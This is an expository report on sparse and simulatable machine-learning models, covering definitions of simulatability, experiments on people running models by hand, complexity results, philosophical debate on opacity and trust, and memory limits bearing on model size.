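# Sparse and simulatable models: building machine-learning models that people can follow

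## What sparse and simulatable models are

A sparse model is a machine-learning model that predicts from few inputs, or in which most of the adjustable numbers are exactly zero. A simulatable model is one that a person can work through in full and reason about, from any input to the output, in reasonable time. Interest in both comes largely from medicine, lending and criminal justice, where people other than the model's builder may want to check or contest a prediction. The two properties often occur together, and researchers commonly treat small models as understandable, but neither property guarantees the other.

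### Models, features and coefficients

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns measurements, called features, into a prediction. A learning algorithm produces the rule from training data, which are past cases with known outcomes. The builders then try the rule on test data, which are cases kept out of training, to estimate how well it will predict new ones.

Suppose that a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within thirty days of discharge. An invented model for the purpose has three features:

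risk in percent = 5 + 4 × (emergency admissions in the past year) + 1 × (days in hospital) + 6 × (1 if the patient lives alone, 0 if not)

For a patient with two emergency admissions, a five-day stay and nobody else at home, the sum is 5 + 8 + 5 + 6, or 24 percent. A nurse can do this sum at the bedside. The model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds the results to a constant. The learning algorithm sets the constant and the coefficients, which are the model's parameters.

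A linear model with twelve features might use the same three plus age, blood pressure, blood sodium, haemoglobin, the number of prescribed drugs and four more, with coefficients such as 0.37 and −1.82. One prediction takes twelve multiplications and twelve additions. Few people could do that in their heads, but most could with a calculator and a few minutes. Whether the model counts as simulatable depends on who has to follow it and how long they have.

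A decision tree is a branching series of questions, and each path through it ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. In a tree that predicts hospital readmission, the first question might be whether the patient had more than one emergency admission in the past year. If so, the next question might be whether the patient lives alone. Otherwise, it might be how long the patient stayed, and the questions continue on either path until a leaf.

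### The definitions

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, describe sparsity as a limit on the number of non-zero parameters, which a builder imposes when they believe that only a few of the available signals matter. In a linear model, a coefficient of zero removes its feature. If nine of the twelve coefficients in the larger readmission model were zero, a user would have only three features to look up. Trees and lists of rules have no coefficients, so people count features, leaves or rules instead, and these counts can't be converted into one another. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (stored example cases that the model compares new cases with), since a single prototype can hold far more information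 than a single feature.

Murdoch and colleagues call a model simulatable if the person meant to interpret it can "internally simulate and reason about its entire decision-making process". The person must be able to do this for any input. They describe this as a very strong constraint, which a model can generally meet only when it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple. Their example is a list of seven if-then rules that estimates the risk of stroke within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A learning algorithm produced the list from the records of 12,586 patients, and a doctor can apply it without arithmetic.

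How much help the person may have is less settled. The word "internally" suggests mental work. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, define simulatability as the ability to run a model without a computer, yet their participants filled in worksheets and could type the final formula into a search engine. The twelve-feature readmission model easily counts as simulatable if such aids are allowed, but not if the person must do all the work mentally.

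### Three levels of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposed a scheme for describing interpretability because papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. It divides transparency, an understanding of how a model works, into three levels. Simulatability, the level that concerns the entire model, means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

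A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The twelve-feature readmission model is decomposable if its users know what blood sodium is and can read each coefficient as the amount of risk that one more unit of a feature adds. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on such readings. In a model of flu risk, for example, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

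Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of simple arithmetic units.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in the broad survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adopt the three levels but nest them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions. If the three readmission features were renamed V1, V2 and V3, the sum would be as easy as before, but nobody could say what its parts mean. Likewise, a small tree is easy to follow even if it came from a trial-and-error search that might have produced a different tree. The nesting makes more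 sense under the survey's own definition of algorithmic transparency, which is the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output, because anyone who can work through a model has some grasp of that. Lipton's version is more useful here because it lets a model have one kind of transparency and lack another.

### Total size and work per prediction

Lipton noticed that simulatability can mean that the whole model is small or that a single prediction takes little work. In a linear model these are much the same, because every prediction uses every coefficient. In a tree they can differ greatly. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions and no early endings contains 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves, but the prediction for any one patient uses only ten of the questions. A nurse with the tree on paper could find a patient's prediction in a minute or two, but could not keep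 the whole tree in mind.

The work per prediction can also vary within one model. Slack and colleagues describe a lopsided tree in which one input reaches its leaf after five questions and another after ten. They count three operations at each question (a look-up, a check for whether the branch has ended, and a comparison) and two at the leaf (a look-up and a check), so the short path takes 17 operations and the long one takes 32.

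Which demand matters depends on the task. Someone checking one patient's score only has to follow that patient's path through the tree, but someone checking whether the tree gives anybody an absurd prediction has to go through all 1,024 leaves.

Neither demand has a numerical threshold. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but adds that the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a calculation of ten thousand steps is only three orders of magnitude longer than one of ten. But even this rough limit is enough to support Lipton's main conclusion that no family of models is inherently simulatable, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

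### Sparse models that nobody can follow

A linear model that uses 50 of a million available features is extremely sparse, but working out a prediction by hand still takes 50 multiplications and as many additions. *Novel feature selection methods for construction of accurate epigenetic clocks* describes a real example, the Hannum clock of 2013. Epigenetic clocks estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA, and this one uses 71 markers out of more than 470,000 sites. Its makers fitted it by elastic net, a relative of the lasso (a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero). The reduction is a great help to a biologist who wants a shortlist of sites to study, but a person calculating the result by hand still has to work through 71 terms.

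Sparsity can mean the proportion of candidate features that a model drops or the number that it keeps. Statisticians who face a million candidate features care about the proportion, but the person who has to run the model cares only about the number kept, because dropped features add no work. If a clinic records only three things about each patient and a linear model uses all three, none of its coefficients is zero, but the model is still very easy to run.

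A low count is not sufficient either, because features can combine in ways that are hard to trace. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, separate the matter into parts by writing any model's prediction as a sum:

prediction = constant + (a separate effect for each feature) + (interactions)

An interaction is present when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Complexity then has three components: how many features the model uses, how complicated the curve of each separate effect is, and how much of the variation in the predictions comes from interactions. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of white wines from eleven chemical measurements. One model used all eleven, but each effect was close to a straight line and there was no measurable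 interaction, so it behaved almost like a linear model. Another was a decision tree that used only four features but was allowed to grow to a depth of fourteen questions, and interactions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in its predictions. The two were almost equally accurate, and the tree would rank as much simpler if complexity were judged only by the number of features. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the function a model computes and not on its form, so even a short tree that is easy to follow can get a high score for complexity.

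A model that uses only three features can still be too complex for a person to follow. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often hundreds, and a hospital could train one on the three readmission features alone. If the forest had 500 trees and following each tree took ten questions, a nurse would have to answer 5,000 questions and average the results to reproduce a single prediction. The nurse would know exactly which facts about the patient the model used but would have no practical way to work out the prediction from them.

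Slack and colleagues trained trees, logistic regressions (linear models whose total a fixed curve converts into a probability) and small neural networks on artificial data with two, three or five features, and asked 1,000 people to work out each model's yes-or-no answer by hand. Of the 930 whose responses they kept, 717 got the tree right and 556 got the neural network right, while guessing would have given about 465. Some needed more than half an hour for a network. Participants then had to predict the model's answer after a small change to the input. They could see their earlier working but had no blank worksheet for a new run. This time 719 were right about the tree. For the neural network, 499 were right, which is statistically no better than guessing. Because the data were artificial and the participants were new to the models, the results are weak evidence about how a trained user would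 do. They do show that a model with as few as two to five features can still be too hard for most people to reason about.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The two questions in that experiment correspond to tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim had named two years earlier. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also knows the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired one. For the patient at 24 percent, the forward task is to compute the sum. A counterfactual task would be to find a change that brings the prediction below 20 percent. Having company at home is one answer, since it takes off 6 points and leaves 18.

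Slack and colleagues imagine a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer wants to check that the score was calculated correctly, which is forward simulation, and to argue about how much it would change if a small fact about the client were different.

Researchers have used different versions of the counterfactual task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict the output for an input that the experimenters had already edited, arguing that this scales better than asking for creative answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task in the same way, while *Rules or Weights?* (2026) keeps the older form, in which the user changes a feature to obtain another prediction. The older form is harder in at least one respect. With a tree, predicting the result of a given edit to the input only requires following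 one more path, but finding an edit that works may require exploring many branches, so the tree's total size matters as well as the length of a path. With a linear model, people can do both versions directly from the coefficients.

### Two meanings of the word

Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs". Their definition resembles Lipton's but doesn't require the person to carry out the computation. Participants in their study looked at explanations of neural networks and guessed what the networks would do, without carrying out the networks' computations themselves.

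More recent work applies the term "simulatability" to explanations rather than models. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, define it as a protocol for evaluating explanations by how well they help a user predict a model's outputs. The "user" is now often a language model that stands in for a person. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents evaluating explanations as the term's original purpose, citing work from 2020 and 2024, although Lipton had used the term in 2016 for stepping through a model's calculations.

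Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted their simulation tasks to work whether the explanation was the model itself or a separate account of it. When the model is its own explanation, as with the three-feature readmission model, the two meanings coincide, because following the explanation means running the model. When the explanation is separate, a model can be simulatable in one sense and not the other. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If that is accurate, an outsider can predict every refusal without knowing any of the arithmetic that produces it. The explanation then scores perfectly on a simulation task, but it doesn't make the model any more simulatable in Lipton's sense.

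From here on, "simulatable" describes only a model that its intended user can run and reason about. If a study measured how well an explanation helped someone predict a model, this report describes it in those words.

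## Deciding whether a person must be able to follow the model's computation

A builder who wants a simulatable model has to keep it small, and needs a reason to accept that limit. The usual reason is that people should understand a model before they rely on it, and that they can understand only what they can follow. In steps, the argument is:

1. To understand a model is to grasp how it gets from an input to an output.
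2. A person can grasp this only by being able to go through the steps of the computation.
3. People can go through only a limited number of steps.
4. Therefore, people can understand only small models.

Nothing follows from this about which model to use without a further premise, that certain decisions call for a model that people understand.

Few writers accept the whole argument. The AI Alignment Forum post *how transparency changed over time* comes close, explaining that early models were interpretable because a person could reproduce their decisions mentally. Lipton ties full understanding to simulatability, which is premise 2, but he treats simulatability as the strictest of several senses of transparency, so he isn't committed to the conclusion.

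Premise 3 has a longer history in the philosophy of computer simulation. Paul Humphreys wrote in 2004 that in many simulations "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder 2026), and he called such processes epistemically opaque. By his definition (quoted in *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek 2018), a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque if the person, being human, could never know them all. These definitions concern what people can know and check, and don't include the claim in premise 2 that going through the steps is the only way to understand.

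The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts premise 3 and the further premise about decisions. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that builders should use models that are interpretable from the start when the stakes are high, as in bail, parole or medical treatment. For data in tables she often favours sparse models, because people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two. But she doesn't accept premise 2. She thinks interpretability means different things in different fields, and one of her examples is a neural network that nobody could run by hand, which identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of stored photographs. Her argument about high-stakes decisions could therefore hold even if premise 2 is false.

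### What there is to understand

Premise 1 is ambiguous. "How it gets from an input to an output" can refer to the sequence of calculations or to the way the output depends on the input. The philosopher Tim Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, focuses on the dependence. He takes the object of understanding to be the function that the model computes, which is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, and calls a person's grasp of it functional interpretability. He sets aside whether the model is right about the world and how training produced it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, treat the latter as a separate source of opacity in neural networks.

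Räz starts with the function because people build these models to make predictions, so nobody understands a model without knowing what it predicts. He considers grasping the function necessary but not sufficient for full understanding. He borrows two proposals from the philosophy of science about what grasping is. In the first, a person grasps something if they can reason about it, manipulate it and say what would happen if things were different. In the second, a person grasps something if they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. Other people can check for either ability, unlike a feeling of understanding, which is private.

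A nurse who has read the three-feature readmission model can tell without adding anything up that one more emergency admission raises the predicted risk more than three extra days in hospital would. This holds for every patient because the same change in a feature always has the same effect in a linear model. Räz notes that only linear models have this property. In a tree, people can't infer the predictions for one group of patients from those for another, so they understand it from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide the patients into groups.

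Generalised additive models are a harder case for premise 2. They replace each coefficient with a curve:

prediction = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

The curve for age might be nearly flat until sixty and steep afterwards. Calculating a point from the formula may be laborious, but anyone can see from a graph where the risk starts to climb. Since the features do not interact, the graph shows the effect of age correctly whatever the patient's other measurements are.

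Räz identifies at least four things that make a function harder to grasp: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves, and interactions that involve more features or take a more complex form. He doubts that these can be combined into a single score. A small decision tree may contain interactions among several features and still be easy to grasp, because each interaction is just a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

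This account defines understanding without reference to calculation, but the two are still connected through the form of the model. Räz himself stresses that people grasp a function through the way it is written, and the written form of a linear model or a tree also gives the steps for calculating its output. The model's size still matters too. And a qualitative grasp is not enough for some purposes. For example, a nurse may know which features raise the risk without knowing whether 24 percent was the correct sum for a particular patient.

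### Whether going through the steps is necessary, or enough

According to Premise 2, a person must be able to go through a model's steps to understand it. Advocates of small models usually also assume the converse, that being able to go through the steps is enough to understand the model. Without that assumption, the argument would rule out large models but would not show that people can understand small ones.

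A clerk could compute a small neural network's output on a worksheet, with boxes in which to multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero. The clerk could fill in every box correctly and still be unable to say which of the patient's features raised the score, or how one more day in hospital would change it. The experiment by Slack and colleagues is consistent with this, since participants did worse at predicting the effect of a small change than at working out a network's answer. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) similarly argue that research that explains AI systems piece by piece fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. The definition of a simulatable model excludes the clerk's case by requiring that the user can reason about the computation as well as carry it out.

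Carrying out the steps isn't always necessary either. The additive model shows this for understanding the function, and similar cases show it for understanding the workings. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an online essay on AI safety, gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by trying many possible continuations and recording which moves tend to turn out well. A person can learn the method in an hour. Nobody could carry out a strong program's search in a reasonable time, but people who know the method understand how the program chooses its moves, because it repeats the same few operations.

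The essay also objects that a simulatable model cannot do its task better than a person, since the person could match it by simulating it. A reader replied that training might produce a very simple rule that nobody had thought of but anyone could follow. This seems right, because a nurse who applies the readmission formula may predict better than they did before seeing it.

### What the limit on steps excludes

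Nobody disputes premise 3, but the limit depends on what counts as a step. Durán and Formanek point out that someone who knows how a half-adder (a small circuit that adds two binary digits) works can take its result as given without tracing its parts. They argue that, for the same reason, a very short program in machine code is not opaque to a person who knows the hardware. Similarly, laboratories calculate estimated kidney function with a formula of their own, but a doctor who knows what the estimate means can treat it as one feature.

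Whether a person can follow a model's computation also depends on the model's size rather than its type, as Lipton argues about compact neural networks. A network with three features, two hidden units and one output has 11 parameters, and a prediction takes 8 multiplications, 8 additions and 2 comparisons with zero. It is quicker to run than the Hannum clock, which is linear but has 71 terms, and much shorter to write down than a full ten-level tree. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily processed features to match neural networks, and users may not know what those features mean.

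Räz accepts that people lose their grasp of a linear model as the number of inputs grows, but replies that this happens with every kind of model. His reply is compatible with Lipton's point. Together they make premise 4 a rough rule about size, which holds within a family of models but is unreliable for comparing models from different families.

### Following with enough paper and time

A defender of premise 2 could drop the requirement of reasonable time and ask only that someone could follow the computation given enough paper and time. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* calls this "theory simulatability", as opposed to "decision simulatability", in which a person can actually step through the procedure and reach the same output.

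Taken literally, the weaker requirement excludes no model. As a commenter on the essay observed, a person with scratch paper can imitate any ordinary computer program. Running a network with a billion parameters might take a billion multiplications. A person who never slept and spent ten seconds on each could finish in about 317 years.

Durán and Formanek face the same difficulty with Humphreys's definition of essential opacity, which depends on what is impossible for a person. It is logically possible for a person to check a trillion steps, so if "impossible" meant logically impossible, no finite computation would be essentially opaque. They therefore take it to mean impossible for human beings with finite time, space and mental capacity. This interpretation restores the practical limit that the weaker requirement was supposed to remove.

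The essay instead lets a person study the algorithm for a few hours, but then requires them to run it on a blank sheet of paper without looking at it again. This test excludes large networks, because nobody can memorise their parameters. Commenters pointed out that it also excludes large decision trees, and the essay's author accepted this. Another commenter objected that someone with the training data could retrain the network by hand and so pass the test. The author answered that this would make the training procedure transparent, but not the trained model.

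One commenter thought that the underlying property was compressibility, meaning that the model has a short description which a person could find and use. The commenter's suggested measure is the smallest value of

length of program + log(running time)

among all programs that produce the same results. Because running time enters only as a logarithm, a very long computation can still score well if a few lines of code describe it, as with Monte Carlo tree search. This is a useful property, but it differs from being able to follow a model in use. Hardly anybody could memorise the 71 coefficients of the Hannum clock, yet anyone holding the list could do the sum, and users normally have the model in front of them.

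### Which questions about a model are hard to answer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how much computing it takes to answer questions about a model's output, without appealing to human psychology. The paper considers models that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose that a hospital flags a patient when

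4A + 3B + 2C ≥ 5

where A is 1 if the patient had several emergency admissions, B is 1 if the patient lives alone, C is 1 if the stay was long, and each is otherwise 0. A patient with all three scores 9. One question is how few facts would have to change to remove the flag. The answer is two, since changing A alone still leaves 5, while changing A and B leaves 2. Another is how few facts are enough to settle the answer. Again it is two, because A and B together give 7 whatever C is, and no single fact reaches 5. A third question is how many of the possible patients with several emergency admissions would get a flag. There are four combinations of B and C, with totals of 4, 6, 7 and 9, so three of the four would.

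Barceló and colleagues proved how difficult such questions become as models grow. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method is that fast for every model of that type. The column for trees also covers diagrams in which branches can rejoin.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
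|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the output? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Does a given set of facts settle the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| How many possible inputs get a yes? | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

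Linear models do well on the first question because it can be answered simply by ranking the features by how strongly each supports the current output, then changing them in that order until the output flips. They do badly on the last question because it amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. That count is manageable when the coefficients are small whole numbers, so all four questions are comparatively easy to answer for a scoring system, which adds small whole-number points.

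The results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear models. Barceló and colleagues also found that the smallest-change question is strictly easier to answer for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, given a limit on the digits in each parameter and an unproved assumption about finer grades of difficulty. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) extends the approach to models that combine many smaller ones, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends it to additive models.

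These theorems bear on premise 2. Working out the output for one given input is easy, in the same technical sense, for all three kinds of model. The models differ only in how hard it is to answer questions about other inputs. A person can therefore be in the clerk's position, able to run a model but unable to answer questions about it.

These results offer less guidance about any particular small model, because they describe the worst case as models grow and measure a computer's effort. With three yes-or-no features, there are only eight possible patients, so a person could list every output and answer all the questions in the table, even for a neural network. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the definitive notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that their rankings depend on the questions they chose.

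### Whether people need to understand the model at all

The further premise that certain decisions call for a model people understand also has critics. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In Krishnan's view, people who call a lack of interpretability "the problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem itself, and the debate should be about what people want interpretability for.

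Räz replies that interpretability can take several forms and still be clear in each. He compares it with mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but mathematicians can tell whether a given proof is acceptable. This answers the complaint about meaning well, but it does less to show that interpretability is worth having for its own sake. A builder can accept Räz's definitions and still ask, as Krishnan does, what they are for.

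A common reason for wanting people to be able to follow a model's computation is trust. But Lipton notes that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. Durán and Formanek develop a similar position, called computational reliabilism. They argue that a person is justified in believing the result of a computation if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable one makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, even if the person drinking the coffee doesn't know how the machine works.

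Since nobody can establish the reliability of an opaque computation by inspecting every step, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- verification and validation, which check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models have in common
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
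- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

They also want reasons to think these methods are themselves reliable, and admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly defends tolerating opacity, arguing that scientists who don't use AI also draw uncertain conclusions whenever they reason from observed cases to new ones.

Durán and Formanek wrote about computer simulations, and the four sources do not all apply equally well to machine learning. A weather simulation starts from equations that physicists have tested separately, so programmers can check the code against them. A model that has learned from hospital records usually has no such equations, so trust in it depends mostly on tests and past performance.

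Grote (2023) objects in *The Allure of Simplicity* that those tests can mislead, because a medical model's results often do not transfer to a new hospital, which may have different patients, cameras or ways of labelling data. He cites a study of neural networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, though many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Larger and more varied data might also fix such faults, and Grote grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. Transparency is valuable because it helps people find faults before they harm patients.

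Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients had in fact died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Even a test on the same hospital's past records might have missed this danger, because it would have counted the predictions as correct.

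Doboszewski and Elder propose a compromise in which astronomers can trust opaque machine-learning methods for making images of black holes, but only where other methods independently check the results. They see little need for interpretable models in such settings. This condition answers much of Grote's objection, but many hospitals and courts would struggle to meet it. For example, a court that detains someone because of a risk score never finds out whether that person would have offended if released.

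### Who needs to follow the model, and for what

Given the objections, builders have no general duty to use models that people can follow, but they can test whether a particular case requires one. The builder names a person and a task that person has to do, then asks whether the person could do it with only the model's outputs and test results. If so, tested performance is enough. Otherwise, the builder has to find out whether the person must follow one calculation, the general effect of each feature, or the whole model.

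A defence lawyer usually needs to follow the exact calculation for one client. Zerilli (2022) notes that people subject to an automated decision may need to know how it came about to challenge or appeal it. A high average accuracy can't show that the facts about this client were right or that the calculation used them properly.

Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending and is in wide use in American courts. It can require more than 130 facts about a person. She points out that if people make typing errors in 1 percent of entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one. If the errors are independent, the figure for 130 entries is about 73 percent, and for a form with three entries it is about 3 percent. For comparison she gives a list of three rules, which she reports to be about as accurate on data from one Florida county. It predicts an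 arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Suppose the client is 22 and the record shows two prior offences. The lawyer can see that the second rule applies. If someone else with the same name committed one of those offences, the lawyer can show that no rule applies and that the prediction should be "no arrest".

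The lawyer can correct the COMPAS form but can't work out how the correction changes the score, because the formula is a trade secret. Rudin adds that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. If so, the lawyer's obstacle is secrecy, and making the model smaller would not remove it. A separate explanation of the score can't replace the formula, because the explanation may rely on different features from the model.

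A clinician at the bedside more often needs to know the general effect of each feature. A computer can do the sum, but the clinician has to decide when to overrule it, and Grote argues that this is hard without knowing whether the basis for the model's prediction agrees with medical knowledge. It also helps to know what the model leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and many may not know about the omission. A doctor who knows the three features of the readmission model can see that it ignores a new diagnosis of cancer. Räz's qualitative grasp is enough for this, and an additive model with clear graphs might serve as well as a short sum. Only experiments can show whether such knowledge leads clinicians to better decisions.

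An auditor has to examine the whole model for faults that could affect anyone, such as the low predicted risk for asthmatic patients. But auditors have days or weeks and can use software, so they seldom need to run the model in their heads. The questions they would use software to answer are similar to those that Barceló and colleagues studied. A model that is too large for a nurse to follow may suit an auditor, provided that its features have clear meanings and that such questions are easy to answer for models of its kind.

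In other cases nobody needs to follow the model. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the examples of advertising, where mistakes do little harm, and software that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan, where a doctor can see the outline and correct it. They don't extend this to self-driving cars, however reliable, because people will want to know why a crash happened. Tested performance is enough when nobody will need to contest or adjust an individual result, and either the new cases resemble the test cases or someone can check each result independently before it does harm. If the hospital acted on the pneumonia model's predictions, new cases would no longer resemble the test cases, because the treatment that produced the data would have changed.

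## Setting how large a model people can follow

Once a builder knows who has to follow a model and for what task, they need to limit the model's size. Researchers have not agreed on a number, partly because they count size in different units, and a limit of seven features is very different from a limit of seven rules. Psychologists' well-known figures for how much people can hold in mind come from tasks unlike reading a formula off a card. More direct evidence comes from a few experiments in which people worked with models or explanations of different sizes.

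### Units of size

Suppose that a decision tree predicts readmission from the same three features as the small linear model. The tree has five questions and six leaves, and each line below follows one path to a leaf:

- more than one emergency admission, lives alone: 27 percent
- more than one emergency admission, lives with others, stay over seven days: 24 percent
- more than one emergency admission, lives with others, shorter stay: 17 percent
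- at most one emergency admission, stay over seven days, lives alone: 22 percent
- at most one emergency admission, stay over seven days, lives with others: 16 percent
- at most one emergency admission, shorter stay: 10 percent.

| Unit | Linear model | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3 | 3 |
| Non-zero coefficients | 3 | none |
| L0 count (all non-zero parameters) | 4 (3 coefficients, 1 constant) | 11 (5 cut-offs, 6 predictions) |
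| Leaves, or rules if each path becomes a rule | none | 6 |
| Path length (questions per prediction) | none | 2 or 3 |
| Arithmetic steps and comparisons per prediction | 6 | 2 or 3 |
| The same, plus look-ups and checks for the end of a branch | 9 | 8 or 11 |

The two models use the same number of features. The tree is nearly three times as large by L0 count, but the linear model takes at least twice as many arithmetic steps and comparisons per prediction. If look-ups and end-of-branch checks also count as steps, as they do for Slack and colleagues, the linear model takes more steps than the tree's short paths and fewer than its long ones. Rules are an especially poor unit for comparing the two, because the linear model would need one rule for each combination of feature values, which makes 100 rules even if nobody has more than four emergency admissions or stays longer than ten days.

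All these counts treat every step as equally hard. Deciding whether a five-day stay is longer than seven days counts as one operation, and so does multiplying −220 by −0.09, a step required by one worksheet in Slack and colleagues' experiment. Counts also miss differences between trees of the same depth. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes 80 models built around known decision trees of one to four levels. The researchers checked how closely a single-field rule could match each tree and concluded that depth alone doesn't capture a rule's complexity. Slack and colleagues cite a 2018 project by Isaac Lage and others that used people's responses to choose between decision trees. The best quantity to minimise, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, varied by dataset.

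### Four items, seven items and interacting variables

Model builders often take their limit on size from psychology, as Rudin does with her figure of seven, give or take two. The figure comes from Miller's (1956) review of experiments on judgement and memory, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In one memory experiment, people heard a list at one item per second and then repeated it. They recalled about nine binary digits, but only about five one-syllable words. A word carries far more information than a binary digit, so Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, or familiar units, and hardly at all by how much information each chunk contains.

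People can therefore remember more by forming larger chunks. Someone who has learned to hear 101 as 5 and 000 as 0 can store three binary digits as a single digit. The psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in such codes until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who had studied the codes for five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than expected, apparently because they lost part of the next group of digits while translating the previous one. Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in so many experiments only by coincidence.

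*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) puts the limit at about four chunks, based on tasks that prevent people from grouping or rehearsing items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes a later experiment in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a well-learned pair. Researchers also disagree about whether the limit is a fixed number. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains that some think memory has a set number of slots, while others think items share a common resource and each memory becomes less precise as more are added.

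*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) studied how people reason about interactions between variables. Thirty academics and graduate students who were used to reading such data matched graphs to verbal descriptions. In hospital terms, a two-way interaction would mean that living alone raises the risk more after a long stay than after a short one. A three-way interaction would mean that this difference is greater for older patients. Participants became significantly slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance.

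None of these results sets a maximum number of features for a model that the user can see, because the items in a memory test disappear, while a formula stays on the page. A nurse working out the readmission score goes from 5 to 13, 18 and 24, and has to remember only the running total and the next product. Adding up the Hannum clock's 71 terms takes no more memory at any one moment, but it takes longer and leaves more room for mistakes. Similarly, someone using a printed tree can keep a finger on the current question.

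Halford and colleagues chose problems that people could not easily split into smaller ones, whereas a linear model splits into one term per feature. Their limit matters more to someone who wants to describe how the effect of living alone depends jointly on age, length of stay and number of drugs, which is a four-way interaction among only four features. A builder who expects users to reason about such interactions should limit how many features interact, but can allow more features whose effects simply add up.

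A decision tree that staff must remember should be smaller than one they can look at as they work. In *Rules or Weights?*, 340 participants predicted the outputs of neural networks that used six features. They received a simplified account of each network as linear weights, a decision tree or a mixture of the two. People who had the tree did significantly worse when they had to recall it than when they could read it, while those who had the weights showed no such difference.

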